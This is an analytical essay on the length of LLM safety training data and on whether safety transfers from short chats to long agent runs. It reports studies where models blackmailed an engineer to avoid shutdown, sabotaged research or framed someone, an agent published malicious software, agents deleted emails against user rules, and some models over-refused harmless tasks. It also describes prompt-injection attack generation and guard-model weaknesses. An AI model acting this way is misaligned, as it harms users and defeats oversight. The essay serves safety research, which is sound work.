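NVIDIA reports the number of examples in its safety data but not their length. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a 550-billion-parameter model, it reused about 45,000 English safety examples from the model's predecessor, Nemotron 3 Super. It translated these into six languages and kept about 15,000 in each, bringing the total to about 135,000.

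NVIDIA's pipeline for generating safety training data does not need long conversation histories. Many of the prompts are harmful requests or jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. For each prompt, the pipeline first selects a response policy, such as offering helpline information, refusing with a brief explanation, or answering only the harmless part of the request. It then generates short reasoning about the risk and a response that follows from it.

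NVIDIA did add single examples of up to 512,000 tokens in the second stage of the same SFT run. These examples taught the model to reason over several documents, scan long texts and query tables. NVIDIA packed its data into sequences of 294,912 tokens in the first stage and 515,000 in the second. If those sequences were full, the two stages processed about 70 billion tokens in total. Lengthening 1% of the safety examples to 100,000 tokens each would have added about 135 million tokens, or 0.2% of that total.

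NVIDIA also trained a separate version of the model specifically to resist indirect prompt injection, then used this "agentic safety teacher" to train the final model. In an indirect injection, the malicious instruction is in material that the agent reads, not in the user's request. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a support ticket that contains an instruction to change a customer's data. To find effective attacks, NVIDIA had one model rewrite each injection until a second model followed it, and discarded the attacks that never worked.

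These tasks involve tools, but the dangerous decision can come as soon as the agent has read one document. NVIDIA doesn't specify whether the agent works through each task live or responds to a stored record. By contrast, its software-engineering teacher model trained on live episodes of up to 200 turns and 192,000 tokens.

An imbalance between safety and agent data also appears in NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2, which used about 4,000 safety samples alongside 822,000 for tool use.

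### Safety data in Beam

Reflection, an American developer of open models, gives more useful figures in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active. Reflection trained two specialised models, one for agent tasks and one for safety and helpfulness, and combined them in a third. For the second of these, the alignment teacher, it lists each type of SFT data by its share of examples and its share of tokens. Dividing one share by the other gives relative lengths:

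| Type of SFT data | Share of examples | Share of tokens | Average length, safety = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing when to abstain from a factual question | 0.91% | 0.03% | 0.3 |
| Safety | 1.62% | 0.18% | 1 |
| Multi-turn instruction following | 2.83% | 0.51% | 1.6 |
| Working with a user and tools | 17.33% | 9.99% | 5 |
| Multi-turn conversation | 15.10% | 24.53% | 15 |
| Questions about long documents | 3.78% | 8.56% | 20 |

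The average safety example is about a ninth as long as the average example in the whole mixture. The long-document questions had inputs of 16,000 to 200,000 tokens, so the average safety example must have between about 800 and 10,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning, which is longer than a classic refusal but much shorter than a long agent run.

Reflection generated these examples by giving a model the company's safety policy along with a request. A judge model discarded bad answers, and another model rewrote the reasoning so that it no longer repeated the policy. Reflection then removed the policy from the prompt before training, which teaches the model to reason without it and, as a side effect, shortens each example.

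Some of the examples are multi-turn conversations, but Reflection trained only on the last turn. The earlier turns can therefore contain harmful answers, and the model learns to stop and refuse at that point without learning to imitate them. However, the model gets no training on the earlier decisions that led to that point.

Reflection gave safety tasks a fixed weight of 5% in its RL mixture. Most had a single turn, and the rest were multi-turn conversations, jailbreaks and tool-use tasks with injections or dangerous tool calls. For a tool-use task, the judge received the earlier turns and a description of the unsafe action. Reflection doesn't state whether these turns came from a live episode. It may well have used stored histories and had the model write only the final turn, as it did in the same training run for tasks on following instructions across a conversation.

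Despite the 5% share, Reflection's alignment training did include some long inputs and long episodes. It had RL tasks on staying faithful to documents, with a particular focus on contexts of more than 32,000 tokens. It also included some of Reflection's tool-use data, whose multi-turn episodes averaged about 13 turns and 30 tool calls.

### A public training run on agent safety

Agarwal and colleagues at Microsoft give a fuller account of live RL for agent safety than either company does. Their method, MOSAIC, has the agent make a plan, optionally write an explicit safety check, and then either act or call a refusal tool. They trained three small models on Agent-SafetyBench, which has about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments. Some tasks are harmful, some are harmless, and others have both a safe and an unsafe solution.

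The run was small enough for one machine with four A100 GPUs:

| Setting | Limit or value |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 2,000 tokens |
| Response | 5,000 tokens |
| One tool output | 1,000 tokens |
| Turns per episode | 20 |
| Episodes per task | 4 |
| Judge | GPT-4o, comparing episodes in pairs |

If the response limit covers all the turns together, no episode had more than 7,000 tokens. Twenty turns would fit only if each was short. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote about 1,170 tokens per turn on harmless tasks in AgentHarm, one of the team's tests, so it would have reached the limit after four turns. A penalty on turns of more than 400 tokens encouraged shorter turns, and the trained model averaged about 260 tokens per turn.

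The team tested the models on tasks and environments that differed from the training data. Each cell shows the result before and after training:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score on AgentHarm (lower is better) | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.09 |
| Harmful tasks refused | 74% → 87% | 86% → 89% | 94% → 88% |
| Harmless tasks refused | 13% → 15% | 13% → 23% | 43% → 19% |
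| Direct prompt injections that succeeded | 55% → 42% | 46% → 29% | 19% → 28% |
| Harmless tasks completed on Agent Security Bench | 90% → 84% | 44% → 85% | 78% → 91% |

Training made Qwen2.5 considerably safer but slightly less useful. Phi-4 had refused too many harmless tasks, and after training it refused fewer of them but became easier to attack. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as adapting to each model's main weakness, which makes Phi-4's result sound better than it was.

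The team also measured how often Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 leaked private information while using tools, a type of harm the training tasks did not cover. After training, leaks fell from 32% to 26% of cases for Qwen2.5 and from 38% to 32% for Phi-4. Short live episodes can therefore teach behaviour that carries over to other kinds of agent task, but none of these results shows whether it carries over to much longer tasks.

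Agarwal and colleagues give no reason for their length limits. Hardware is a plausible reason, since Luo and colleagues measured a 9,500-token limit for GRPO on one 80 GB GPU with ordinary checkpointing. But many Agent-SafetyBench tasks need few steps, so higher limits alone wouldn't have produced long episodes.

### How long public safety data is

Public safety data ranges from one-line refusals to sequences of 32,000 tokens. The figures use different units because developers and researchers rarely report lengths in the same way:

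| Data | Purpose | Typical length or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusals in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* | Training | Refusals of about 17 words |
| Outright refusals in *UpSafe°C* | Analysis of responses | Median of 48 characters |
| *RUBAS*, by Loye and colleagues | RL | At most 4 turns |
| Agent-SafetyBench, as Agarwal and colleagues used it | RL | At most 20 turns, with responses of up to 5,000 tokens |
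| ATBench | Testing | 9 turns and 3,950 tokens on average |
| *HINTBench* | Testing | 24 steps on average |
| *LongSafety* | SFT | Up to 32,000 tokens |

Only *LongSafety* has long training examples, and their length comes from long documents rather than a long series of agent actions. The longer agent records are in test sets. A team that wants to train on violations that occur after 40 turns will find little usable data in these collections, whatever its compute budget.

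Such a team could convert a test set into training data, as Agarwal and colleagues did, but would then need a different test. The records in *HINTBench* also end in errors that an agent should avoid. Before using them for SFT, someone would have to write the correct action at the point where the agent went wrong and check that the earlier steps are worth imitating.

### The reasons that developers state

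| Developer | What it kept short | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen2.5 | RL, including harmlessness | Compute cost, too few reward models for long tasks |
| Alibaba, Qwen2.5-1M | Preference pairs | Short pairs were sufficient |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Preference optimisation | No harm to long-context performance |
| Microsoft, MOSAIC | Live safety episodes | None |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Ultra | Injection tasks that need only a short history | None |
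| Reflection, Beam | Safety SFT and most safety RL | None |

None of these developers says that cost is why its safety data in particular is short. The Qwen2.5 report comes closest, but its explanation applies to all of the model's RL. Other developers may have said so elsewhere, or may have reasons they haven't published.

Developers' silence about cost is weak evidence that it did not determine the length of their safety data, because they do mention cost when it affects other decisions. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on software engineering in a separate RL stage because the slow, long episodes would have delayed the shorter tasks. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA compared each of 16 responses only with the next one, because comparing all 120 pairs would have taken too much compute.

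### Weighing cost against the other explanations

Cost is a poor explanation for short safety examples in SFT at a large developer. If Reflection had made every safety example as long as its average long-document question, safety tokens would have grown from 0.18% to about 3.7% of the original token total, making the whole mixture about 3.5% larger.

Tokens in long sequences take more GPU time, but Reflection's measurements suggest that the difference is manageable. During an earlier training phase, its GPUs ran at 13.7% of their peak rate with a context of 32,000 tokens and at 7.7% with 512,000. Reflection leaves attention out of this calculation, so the rates are proportional to the number of tokens processed per second, and each token took about 1.8 times as long at the greater length. The comparison is rough because the two runs may have differed in other ways, but the extra safety tokens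 would probably have added less than 10% to the GPU time for SFT, and lengthening a tenth of the examples would have added less than 1%.

Compute matters more in RL, although a large developer has enough for a good deal of it. Reflection's main RL campaign for agent tasks produced over 100 million episodes in four weeks on 10,500 GPUs, or at least 14 episodes per GPU-hour. At that average rate, the 54,000 episodes that yield a thousand mixed groups at a violation rate of 2% would take 3,800 GPU-hours, or 0.05% of the campaign's total. Long safety episodes would take more compute than this average because the campaign also included mathematics and other tasks without long histories. Even at ten times the average, they would use only about half a percent of the campaign's GPU-hours.

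Hardware constrains small teams more than larger developers. On four GPUs, memory limits the length of an episode, and generating tens of thousands of long episodes would take months. These constraints are a good explanation for why public research on agent safety uses short episodes, and they probably affect larger developers indirectly, since those developers draw on public datasets.

Reflection kept the training runs for its alignment teacher short so that people could inspect the model regularly and adjust the rewards. Long safety episodes would also slow each round of inspection and adjustment, even if the total GPU time was small. Reflection doesn't make this argument, but NVIDIA gave software engineering its own stage, which shows that slow episodes can affect how a developer organises training.

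**Scoring long episodes**

Qwen2.5's second reason, the lack of good reward models, has held up better than its first. In 2026, Reflection still found that judge models become less reliable as the input gets longer. For questions about documents, it avoided the problem by generating the documents from a database, so that a program could calculate the correct answer. It notes that safety is hard to check with a program.

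NVIDIA's injection tasks are an exception. The attacker wants the agent to call one particular tool with particular arguments, and a program can detect that call whether it comes after three turns or 300. The same check would work for other harms that a developer can define in advance as a forbidden action, such as deleting a certain database. It doesn't help if the harm depends on the agent's reasons or on a combination of individually harmless steps. Judges have flaws even on short episodes. In one training run by Agarwal and colleagues, the judge preferred whichever episode it saw first in about 60% of comparisons.

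This explanation is convincing for RL but less so for SFT. A developer only has to check each SFT example once, so it can spend more on each check than it could if it had to check millions of RL episodes.

**Producing and checking the examples**

Yang and colleagues write that human annotation of long tasks can be expensive and unreliable. They had Qwen2.5 write questions about random parts of long documents, then used an agent that could search and read step by step to answer them from the whole text. Safety teams also generate much of their data automatically. In each round of work on Beam, Reflection trained a model, looked for prompts that made it comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, and added those prompts to the next round's data.

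Automatic generation makes long examples easier to write, but a person checking that an agent did nothing wrong in 40 turns still has to read all 40. Annotation effort therefore likely influences the length of safety training data to some extent, particularly data bought from outside suppliers, but none of the developers reports how much.

**Definitions of harm from the chatbot era**

Developers also tend to reuse safety data from one model to the next. NVIDIA reused core prompts from Nemotron 3 Nano for Super, and then the whole English set from Super for Ultra. It changed much else, including the languages, response policies and jailbreaks, but a request for dangerous instructions is still a single message. Anthropic's safety data for Claude 4 was also mostly chat.

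This definition is reasonable for many harms. A request for help with a weapon is dangerous in the first message, and 30,000 tokens of unrelated history wouldn't help describe the harm. The definition fits less well when an agent does damage through a series of steps. Reflection and NVIDIA have both added tool-use tasks for this reason, but both started with prompt injection, where the attacker's instruction makes the harmful act easy to identify. Neither company describes safety tasks like those in *HINTBench*, where an agent causes harm without an attacker.

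The habit explains the short safety examples in SFT better than cost does. By 2026, both companies were training on very long documents in the same SFT runs as their short safety examples. If compute had been the main obstacle, at least a few long safety examples should have appeared once the runs included long sequences. The companies may have tried such examples and found no benefit, but neither reports doing so.

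During RL, Beam's alignment teacher improved its refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms, but its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. The next stage of training reversed most of that loss. A developer that sees this trade-off has a good reason to limit the share of safety data in the training mixture, though not its length, even with unlimited compute.

**The belief that short data is enough**

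Alibaba and Meta both state some version of the belief that a model applies what it learns from short examples at any length. If this is true, all the other explanations matter less, because long safety data would waste compute no matter how efficient training became. Their evidence is about preferences and general performance in long contexts. Neither company supports its decision to use short safety data by comparing how often a model refuses the same harmful request after a few hundred tokens and after a hundred thousand.

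## Whether safety learned on short examples holds in long contexts

Training on short safety examples saves compute overall only if the model still behaves safely in contexts much longer than the ones it trained on. Otherwise, the developer uses less compute in training but has to deal with the failures later.

A long agent run differs from a short request in at least three ways. It contains more tokens, has more turns, and usually involves tools. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents, warn that researchers often confuse the number of tokens with the number of turns. A model's context window limits how many tokens it can attend to at once, but the number of turns depends on the task. Software that summarises earlier turns can fit a task with many turns into a short context, and one question about a book can fill a long context in a single turn.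 Safety training could therefore carry over to more tokens and still fail with more turns. Tool use can also vary separately, since an agent can do damage with its first tool call, a few hundred tokens into a run.

### Ordinary skills

The best evidence for short data comes from capability training. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 40 billion tokens, with sequences of up to about half a million tokens. They then fine-tuned this model, ProLong, on chats that average 1,200 tokens and never exceed 4,100. In other runs they mixed in long examples written by a language model. They tested the results on tasks such as answering questions about whole books:

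| Long examples, share of SFT tokens | Average score on long tasks |
|---|---|
| 0% | 55.7 |
| 1% | 54.1 |
| 3% | 53.5 |
| 10% | 53.9 |
| 50% | 43.3 |

The long examples didn't help, and a large share of them clearly did harm. Using a stronger model to write them didn't change the result.

But Gao and colleagues had already spent 14,400 H100-hours training ProLong on long sequences before fine-tuning began. They suggest that long SFT data helped in earlier work because those models had seen too little long text beforehand. A short example can teach a model how to respond, and the model can combine that with reading skills it already has. The ProLong experiments did not cover preference optimisation or RL, though Alibaba and Meta reported similar findings when they kept their preference data short.

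Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Long Helps Short*, used the same long-context base model to test the opposite direction, how fine-tuning on long data affects results on short tests. They fine-tuned the model separately on two short datasets and three long ones, using a billion tokens each time. On nine short tests, the models trained on short data averaged 53.4 and 57.5, and those trained on long data averaged 57.8 to 58.3. Long data did not lower the average, though the gain over the better short dataset was under one point. *LongForge* (2026) has similar results for newer long data. On Llama 3.1 8B, its two mixtures gave higher averages on short tests than any of seven other datasets, and on Qwen3.5-4B they came within 0.8 points of the best dataset.

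Training on long data had the side effect of making the model more likely to accept false statements in its prompt. Zheng and colleagues put a false statement in the prompt, such as that the Chinese city of Shijiazhuang is in the USA, and then asked whether the city was in China. The model trained on short data answered 99.8% of such questions correctly, while the model trained on long data answered only 50% correctly, no better than chance. Mixing short and long data reduced this bias. The long dataset in this test trains models to answer from supplied documents, so its content may matter as much as its length. Relying more on context may make a model better at following a rule from 30 turns ago but also more likely to obey an instruction that an attacker has planted in a document, though Zheng and colleagues tested neither effect.

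### The same safety examples with and without the long text

*LongSafety* comes closest to a direct test for safety. Its training set contains 17,000 examples with an average length of 40,900 tokens. In five of its eight tasks, the long text is harmless and the danger is in the question. In two tasks, part of the text is harmful, and in one, all of it is.

The team trained its 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on 16 A100 GPUs for 1,000 steps of 8 sequences, each up to 32,000 tokens long. Training on 8,000 sequences of that maximum length would take about 38 GPU-hours at the rate Bekman and colleagues measured on H100s, and would cost $170 at Nebius's price.

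To test the models, the team wrote about 1,000 multiple-choice questions on long texts. Each question has four options, which correspond to misunderstanding the task, missing the relevant information, noticing the danger but responding unsafely, and responding safely. The table shows how often each model chose the safe response, along with its average on two short safety tests:

| Model | Long texts, before → after | Short tests, before → after |
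|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2 → 50.6 | 41.1 → 51.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.8 → 52.2 | 40.2 → 57.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.4 → 66.5 | 33.6 → 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.7 → 42.8 | 44.0 → 61.4 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 40.9 → 47.2 | 59.7 → 69.6 |
| InternLM3-8B | 48.4 → 56.3 | 55.1 → 74.4 |

Average scores for general ability also rose slightly in all six models. On the long safety test, every model improved more on tasks absent from its training data than on tasks it had trained on. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, went from 46.4 to 69.4 on the new tasks and from 59.0 to 62.2 on the familiar ones. The models therefore seem to have learned something more general than the answers to particular tasks.

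The gains mostly held when the test limit was raised from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. At the higher limit, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 49.6 to 64.6, but Llama 3.1 8B improved only from 49.3 to 50.7. These results are weaker evidence about length than the 128,000-token limit suggests, because the test examples average 41,900 tokens. The higher limit probably kept the software from cutting long examples short but left most examples well below 128,000 tokens.

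The most useful experiment is the control, which uses the short version of the training data, without the long text. The team mixed each safety dataset in equal parts with LongAlign, a general dataset of long documents. HH-RLHF and BeaverTails are widely used sets of short safety examples:

| Safety data | Llama, long texts | Qwen, long texts | Llama, short tests | Qwen, short tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
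| None (original model) | 43.2 | 51.4 | 41.1 | 33.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 44.7 | 52.3 | 43.9 | 43.7 |
| BeaverTails | 46.4 | 50.8 | 39.4 | 37.9 |
| *LongSafety*, short version | 50.4 | 59.1 | 44.2 | 45.2 |
| *LongSafety*, full version | 54.5 | 63.7 | 54.7 | 55.5 |

In both models, the short version achieved a little over 60% of the full version's gain on long texts. *LongSafety* concludes that short safety data plus general long data can't replace long safety data. The full version did score higher, but the results on the short tests seem to complicate that conclusion.

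The full version also did much better on the short tests, where both the questions and the texts are short, so an inability to handle long texts can't explain that difference. Part of it may come from how the team built the short version, because a response that deals with a harmful passage makes little sense once the passage is gone. Some of the short examples may have been bad, in which case the control underestimates how well training on well-written short data can work.

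The content of the data mattered at least as much as its length. HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, which are also short, barely changed the scores on long texts. The comparison holds the number of examples fixed rather than the GPU-hours, so *LongSafety* did not test what a hundred times as many good short examples would achieve for about the same compute.

Both kinds of safety score stopped improving after about 400 steps, or 3,200 examples, so even a team that needs long safety data for SFT may not need much of it. At the rate above, 3,200 long examples would take about 15 H100-hours and cost less than $70.

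All six models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Choosing the safe option from a list is also easier than producing a safe response, and none of the tasks involves an agent acting over many steps.

### From chat to agent actions

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with safety training that did not transfer reliably from chat to agentic use. Nearly all the safety data for its Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough when people used models mainly for chat. But when the models acted as agents in fictional dilemmas, they sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

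The team thinks the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories because the training didn't cover such situations. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

The team then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it took a harmful action in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

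| Added training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Safe choices in scenarios close to the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with better-reasoned responses | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | 85 million | About 1% |
| Chat advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The first added dataset helped only a little, although the model made the safe choice in all of the roughly 10,000 transcripts. To get better responses, the team gave the model extra instructions about ethics while it wrote them, then removed those instructions before training. The new responses explained why the harmful option was wrong instead of just ignoring it.

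In the chat advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, without tools. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios close to the test. Most of this effect depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%.

A model trained on scenarios close to the test can also do well on it and still misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

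Kutasov and colleagues also changed the chat tasks used in RL. They added descriptions of tools that were never useful for the task and used more varied system prompts (the developer's instructions to the model), but kept the users' requests the same. Models trained on a mixture that included these tasks improved slightly but significantly faster on the agent scenarios. The tool descriptions and system prompts changed together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

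In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though this text contained no conversations. The benefits of such documents persisted through later RL.

These results are strong evidence of transfer from chat to tool use, but they provide little evidence about long contexts, because the 10,000 transcripts average about 3,000 tokens, less than a tenth of *LongSafety*'s average. At that length, 3 million tokens would make about 1,000 examples, and one pass over them would take about five GPU-minutes for a model the size of Llama 8B. The same number of tokens would make only about 90 examples of 32,768 tokens.

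Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Opus 4.5. Claude Mythos 5 presumably had this training too, yet it published malicious software during a very long run. It chose that plan early in the run, so the run's length is not an obvious cause.

### Adding only length

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, varied length while keeping the tasks the same. They took harmful and harmless agent tasks from AgentHarm and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, which was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles or descriptions of other tasks. With random padding after the task, refusals of harmful requests changed differently in each model:

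- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% without padding and about 40% at 200,000 tokens.
- Grok 4 Fast started at about 80%. Its rate at 200,000 tokens was about 10% according to the paper's abstract, and about half the original rate according to its results section.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, then more often near its limit of 128,000.
- GPT-5 kept a high refusal rate throughout.

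Fewer refusals did not always mean more harm. Grok 4 Fast lost most of its ability to complete tasks between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens of padding, and at 200,000 it completed no harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, so some of its new refusals may reflect confusion rather than caution. Hadeliya and colleagues doubt that safety training caused these refusals. Padding before the task did less damage than padding after it, probably because the request was then closer to the point where the model acted.

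The results show that a refusal rate measured on short prompts poorly predicts behaviour at 100,000 tokens. They don't establish whether longer safety examples would fix this, because the team didn't train any models and the developers' training data is unknown. All four models also date from 2025, and random tokens are not much like a real agent's history.

*LongGuard* (2026) found a more regular decline in guard models, which are separate classifiers that screen text for harmful content. The models detected fewer harmful passages as the harmless text around each passage grew longer, whether that text was English encyclopedia articles, chat, code or Chinese. A developer who uses such a classifier to score long episodes may therefore miss violations in training as well.

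### Many turns in few tokens

Suppose a user tells an agent to clean up an inbox but to ask before deleting anything. After dozens of harmless exchanges about other matters, the user asks it to continue with the inbox, and it deletes emails without asking. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, tested 103 scenarios of this kind. Each had a short and a long history, and in each case the user either repeated the safety rule at the end or didn't. The table shows how often the agent completed the task but broke the rule:

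| Model | Short, rule repeated | Short, not repeated | Long, rule repeated | Long, not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

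GPT-5.5 broke the rule more often only when the history was long and the user did not repeat the rule. For their main result, Shen and colleagues count only cases where the agent broke the rule but had followed it in the matching long conversation with the rule repeated. By this stricter measure, the rate for GPT-5.5 was 11.5% (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 17.1%).

These histories have 56 to 160 turns but only 6,000 to 6,176 tokens, so a typical turn is a sentence or two. All of the models can read much longer histories. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the effects of many turns and changes of subject, but little about the effects of length in tokens.

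The agents also seem able to follow the rules. For Qwen3.5-4B, violations fell from 31.1% to 4.3% after adding a component that finds the relevant earlier rule and repeats it in the current request. The main difficulty is applying an old rule to a new request, and short examples that put the rule right next to the request don't require this.

Small failure rates add up over a long deployment. If the chance of a violation is at least ε at every opportunity, however the earlier ones went, then over n opportunities:

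chance of at least one violation ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1%, the chance that an agent breaks a rule at least once in 100 opportunities is at least 63%. The measured rates don't give ε directly because they are averages over different scenarios, and an agent may follow some rules reliably and often break others.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, did compare training data. They worked with models that read images and text, and tested them on single requests and on conversations of up to ten turns in which a user gradually works towards something harmful. These are the safety scores for Qwen2.5-VL-3B:

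| Training | Single-turn tests | Multi-turn tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 48.3 | 12.6 |
| TIS, an existing single-turn method | 73.2 | 26.9 |
| SPA-VL, a single-turn dataset | 73.5 | 23.8 |
| Multi-turn SFT | 79.9 | 41.6 |
| Multi-turn SFT and RL | 81.8 | 55.6 |

Much of the fall from 73.2 to 26.9 comes from the harder multi-turn test, since the original model's score falls by an even larger proportion. A single response passes if it gets full marks for safety, but a conversation has to average close to full marks for both safety and helpfulness. Single-turn training with TIS still more than doubled the multi-turn score.

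A separate comparison by Hu and colleagues avoids this problem by using the same multi-turn tests throughout. SFT on single-turn data raised the score from 12.6 to 21.8, about a third of the gain from SFT on multi-turn data, which raised it to 41.6. Adding RL lowered the score to 17.1 with single-turn data but raised it to 55.5 with multi-turn data. Some of the multi-turn advantage may come from the amount of training text, since a six-turn conversation contains more than a single exchange. Hu and colleagues also tested only small models and used a language model for scoring.

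Safety learned on longer inputs transferred well to shorter ones, as it did in *LongSafety*. The models with multi-turn training also had the best scores on single requests.

### Which kinds of transfer have support

The five works on safety varied different things:

| Work | Tokens | Turns | Tools | Compares training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LongSafety* | Up to 32,000, or the same examples without the long text | Mostly one question | None | Yes |
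| Kutasov and colleagues | About 3,000 in the transcripts close to the test | Not varied separately | Absent in the chat advice, present in the test | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues | Not varied separately | One, or up to ten | None | Yes |
| Hadeliya and colleagues | Up to 200,000 of padding | Same tasks throughout | Always present | No |
| Shen and colleagues | About 6,000 in long histories | 56 to 160 in long histories | Always present | No |

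Transfer from chat to tool use has the strongest support, provided that the training responses include well-explained reasons. Transfer from short to long text is good for ordinary skills and partial for safety, though the safety test probably understates the transfer. Transfer from one turn to many is the weakest of the three. None of these works compares safety training on short and long examples for agent runs of 100,000 tokens with many turns and tools.

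Training directly on conversations with many turns, where transfer is weakest, can take much less compute than training on very long sequences. In SFT of Llama 8B, a 6,000-token conversation takes as much compute as about 13 examples of 500 tokens, compared with about 100 for a 32,768-token example. A team could therefore add many more turns to its training conversations without using very long sequences.

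A direct comparison would also be affordable, at about $400 before testing. A team could write the same 3,200 safety decisions in four formats: short chats, questions after a long document, conversations with a hundred short turns, and agent records of 32,000 tokens. It could then train a separate copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on each set. At the rates given earlier, the four training runs would take about 31 H100-hours, and generating the agent records would take another 56.

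## Cheaper ways to train safety for long contexts

Sparse attention and asynchronous rollouts reduce the resources needed to run long episodes. Skipping most of these episodes can save more, but every way of doing so leaves out something the model would learn from a full episode.

### Training one decision on a stored history

In a run of 40 turns, safety may depend on a single step. A developer can take the record of such a run and use everything before that step as the prompt. The model then writes only the next action, and training rewards or penalises that action alone. The developer doesn't need to start a sandbox or wait for tools to respond.

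Suppose the history has 30,000 tokens, made up of 40 turns in which the agent wrote 300 tokens and read 450. In a live episode the model has to generate 12,000 tokens, compared with 300 for a single decision. These are estimates for Llama 8B with groups of eight, at the memory and arithmetic rates used earlier and without idle time:

| GPU-seconds per response | Live episode | Stored history, processed for each response | Stored history, shared by the group |
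|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Generating | 8.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Updating | 4.3 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 14.0 | 6.2 | 1.2 |

Generation takes about a twentieth of the time, not a fortieth, because all 300 tokens come at the end, where the KV cache is largest. The update takes as long as before unless the responses share one copy of the history. Activation memory doesn't shrink either. The saving is probably larger than the table shows, since a live software-repair episode took 92 GPU-seconds in practice, partly because of start-up delays and idle GPUs.

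But a live episode trains up to 40 decisions, so it takes less compute per decision. A stored history is better when the model rarely goes wrong at most of those decisions. At a violation rate of 2%, it takes about 750 GPU-seconds to get one group of eight live episodes with mixed scores, even without idle time. If the developer cuts the stored history at a point where the model goes wrong half the time, nearly every group has mixed scores. Each group then takes about 10 GPU-seconds if the history is shared, or 50 if it isn't.

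*PivotRL* (2026), from NVIDIA and UC Berkeley, describes running RL on single turns taken from stored expert runs. On tool-use and software tasks, 71% of randomly chosen turns gave no signal because the sampled actions all succeeded or all failed. The team therefore sampled actions at each turn before training and kept only the turns with mixed results and a low average score. It also rewarded any action that worked. Rewarding only exact copies of the expert's action had scored 57.3 on a tool-use test, below the 58.4 from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same data.

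With both changes, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 63.8 on that test. On SWE-bench, the method was competitive with full-episode RL while using a quarter of the rollout turns, although SFT on the same data did better (37.4 compared with 32.7). But SFT lowered scores on unrelated tasks such as mathematics by 9.5 points on average, while single-turn RL left them almost unchanged. NVIDIA has since used the method for several specialist models behind *Nemotron 3 Ultra*. It still trained the software-engineering specialist on full episodes afterwards, so it doesn't appear to treat single-turn RL as a complete replacement.

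None of these tests measured safety, but other teams have applied the idea to it. *COMPASS* (2026) pairs an unsafe action at one step of a search agent's run with a safe alternative in the same format, then applies DPO at that step. *SafeBranch* (2026) builds similar pairs for embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. It argues that preferences between whole episodes spread the training signal over every step, so a model can learn the wrong difference between the episodes. In one example, an agent trained that way put a peach on a dirty plate and stopped without wiping the plate.

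*StepSafe* (2026) describes a guardrail, a separate model that monitors an agent. Training compares several responses to the same partial record and rewards the guardrail for letting the agent continue while no risk is visible, asking a question while that could still avert harm, and stopping the agent before the harm is irreversible. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 53.0 on five agent-safety benchmarks, and a rival open guardrail scored 46.2. The score is the percentage of unsafe cases detected minus the percentage of false alarms.

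The main weakness of stored histories is that they come from another model or an older version of the same one, so they may include situations the model in training would never get into and leave out some that it would. Training on one step also teaches the model nothing about the choices before it, such as Claude Mythos 5's early decision to upload malicious software.

### Transferring preferences from short inputs to long ones

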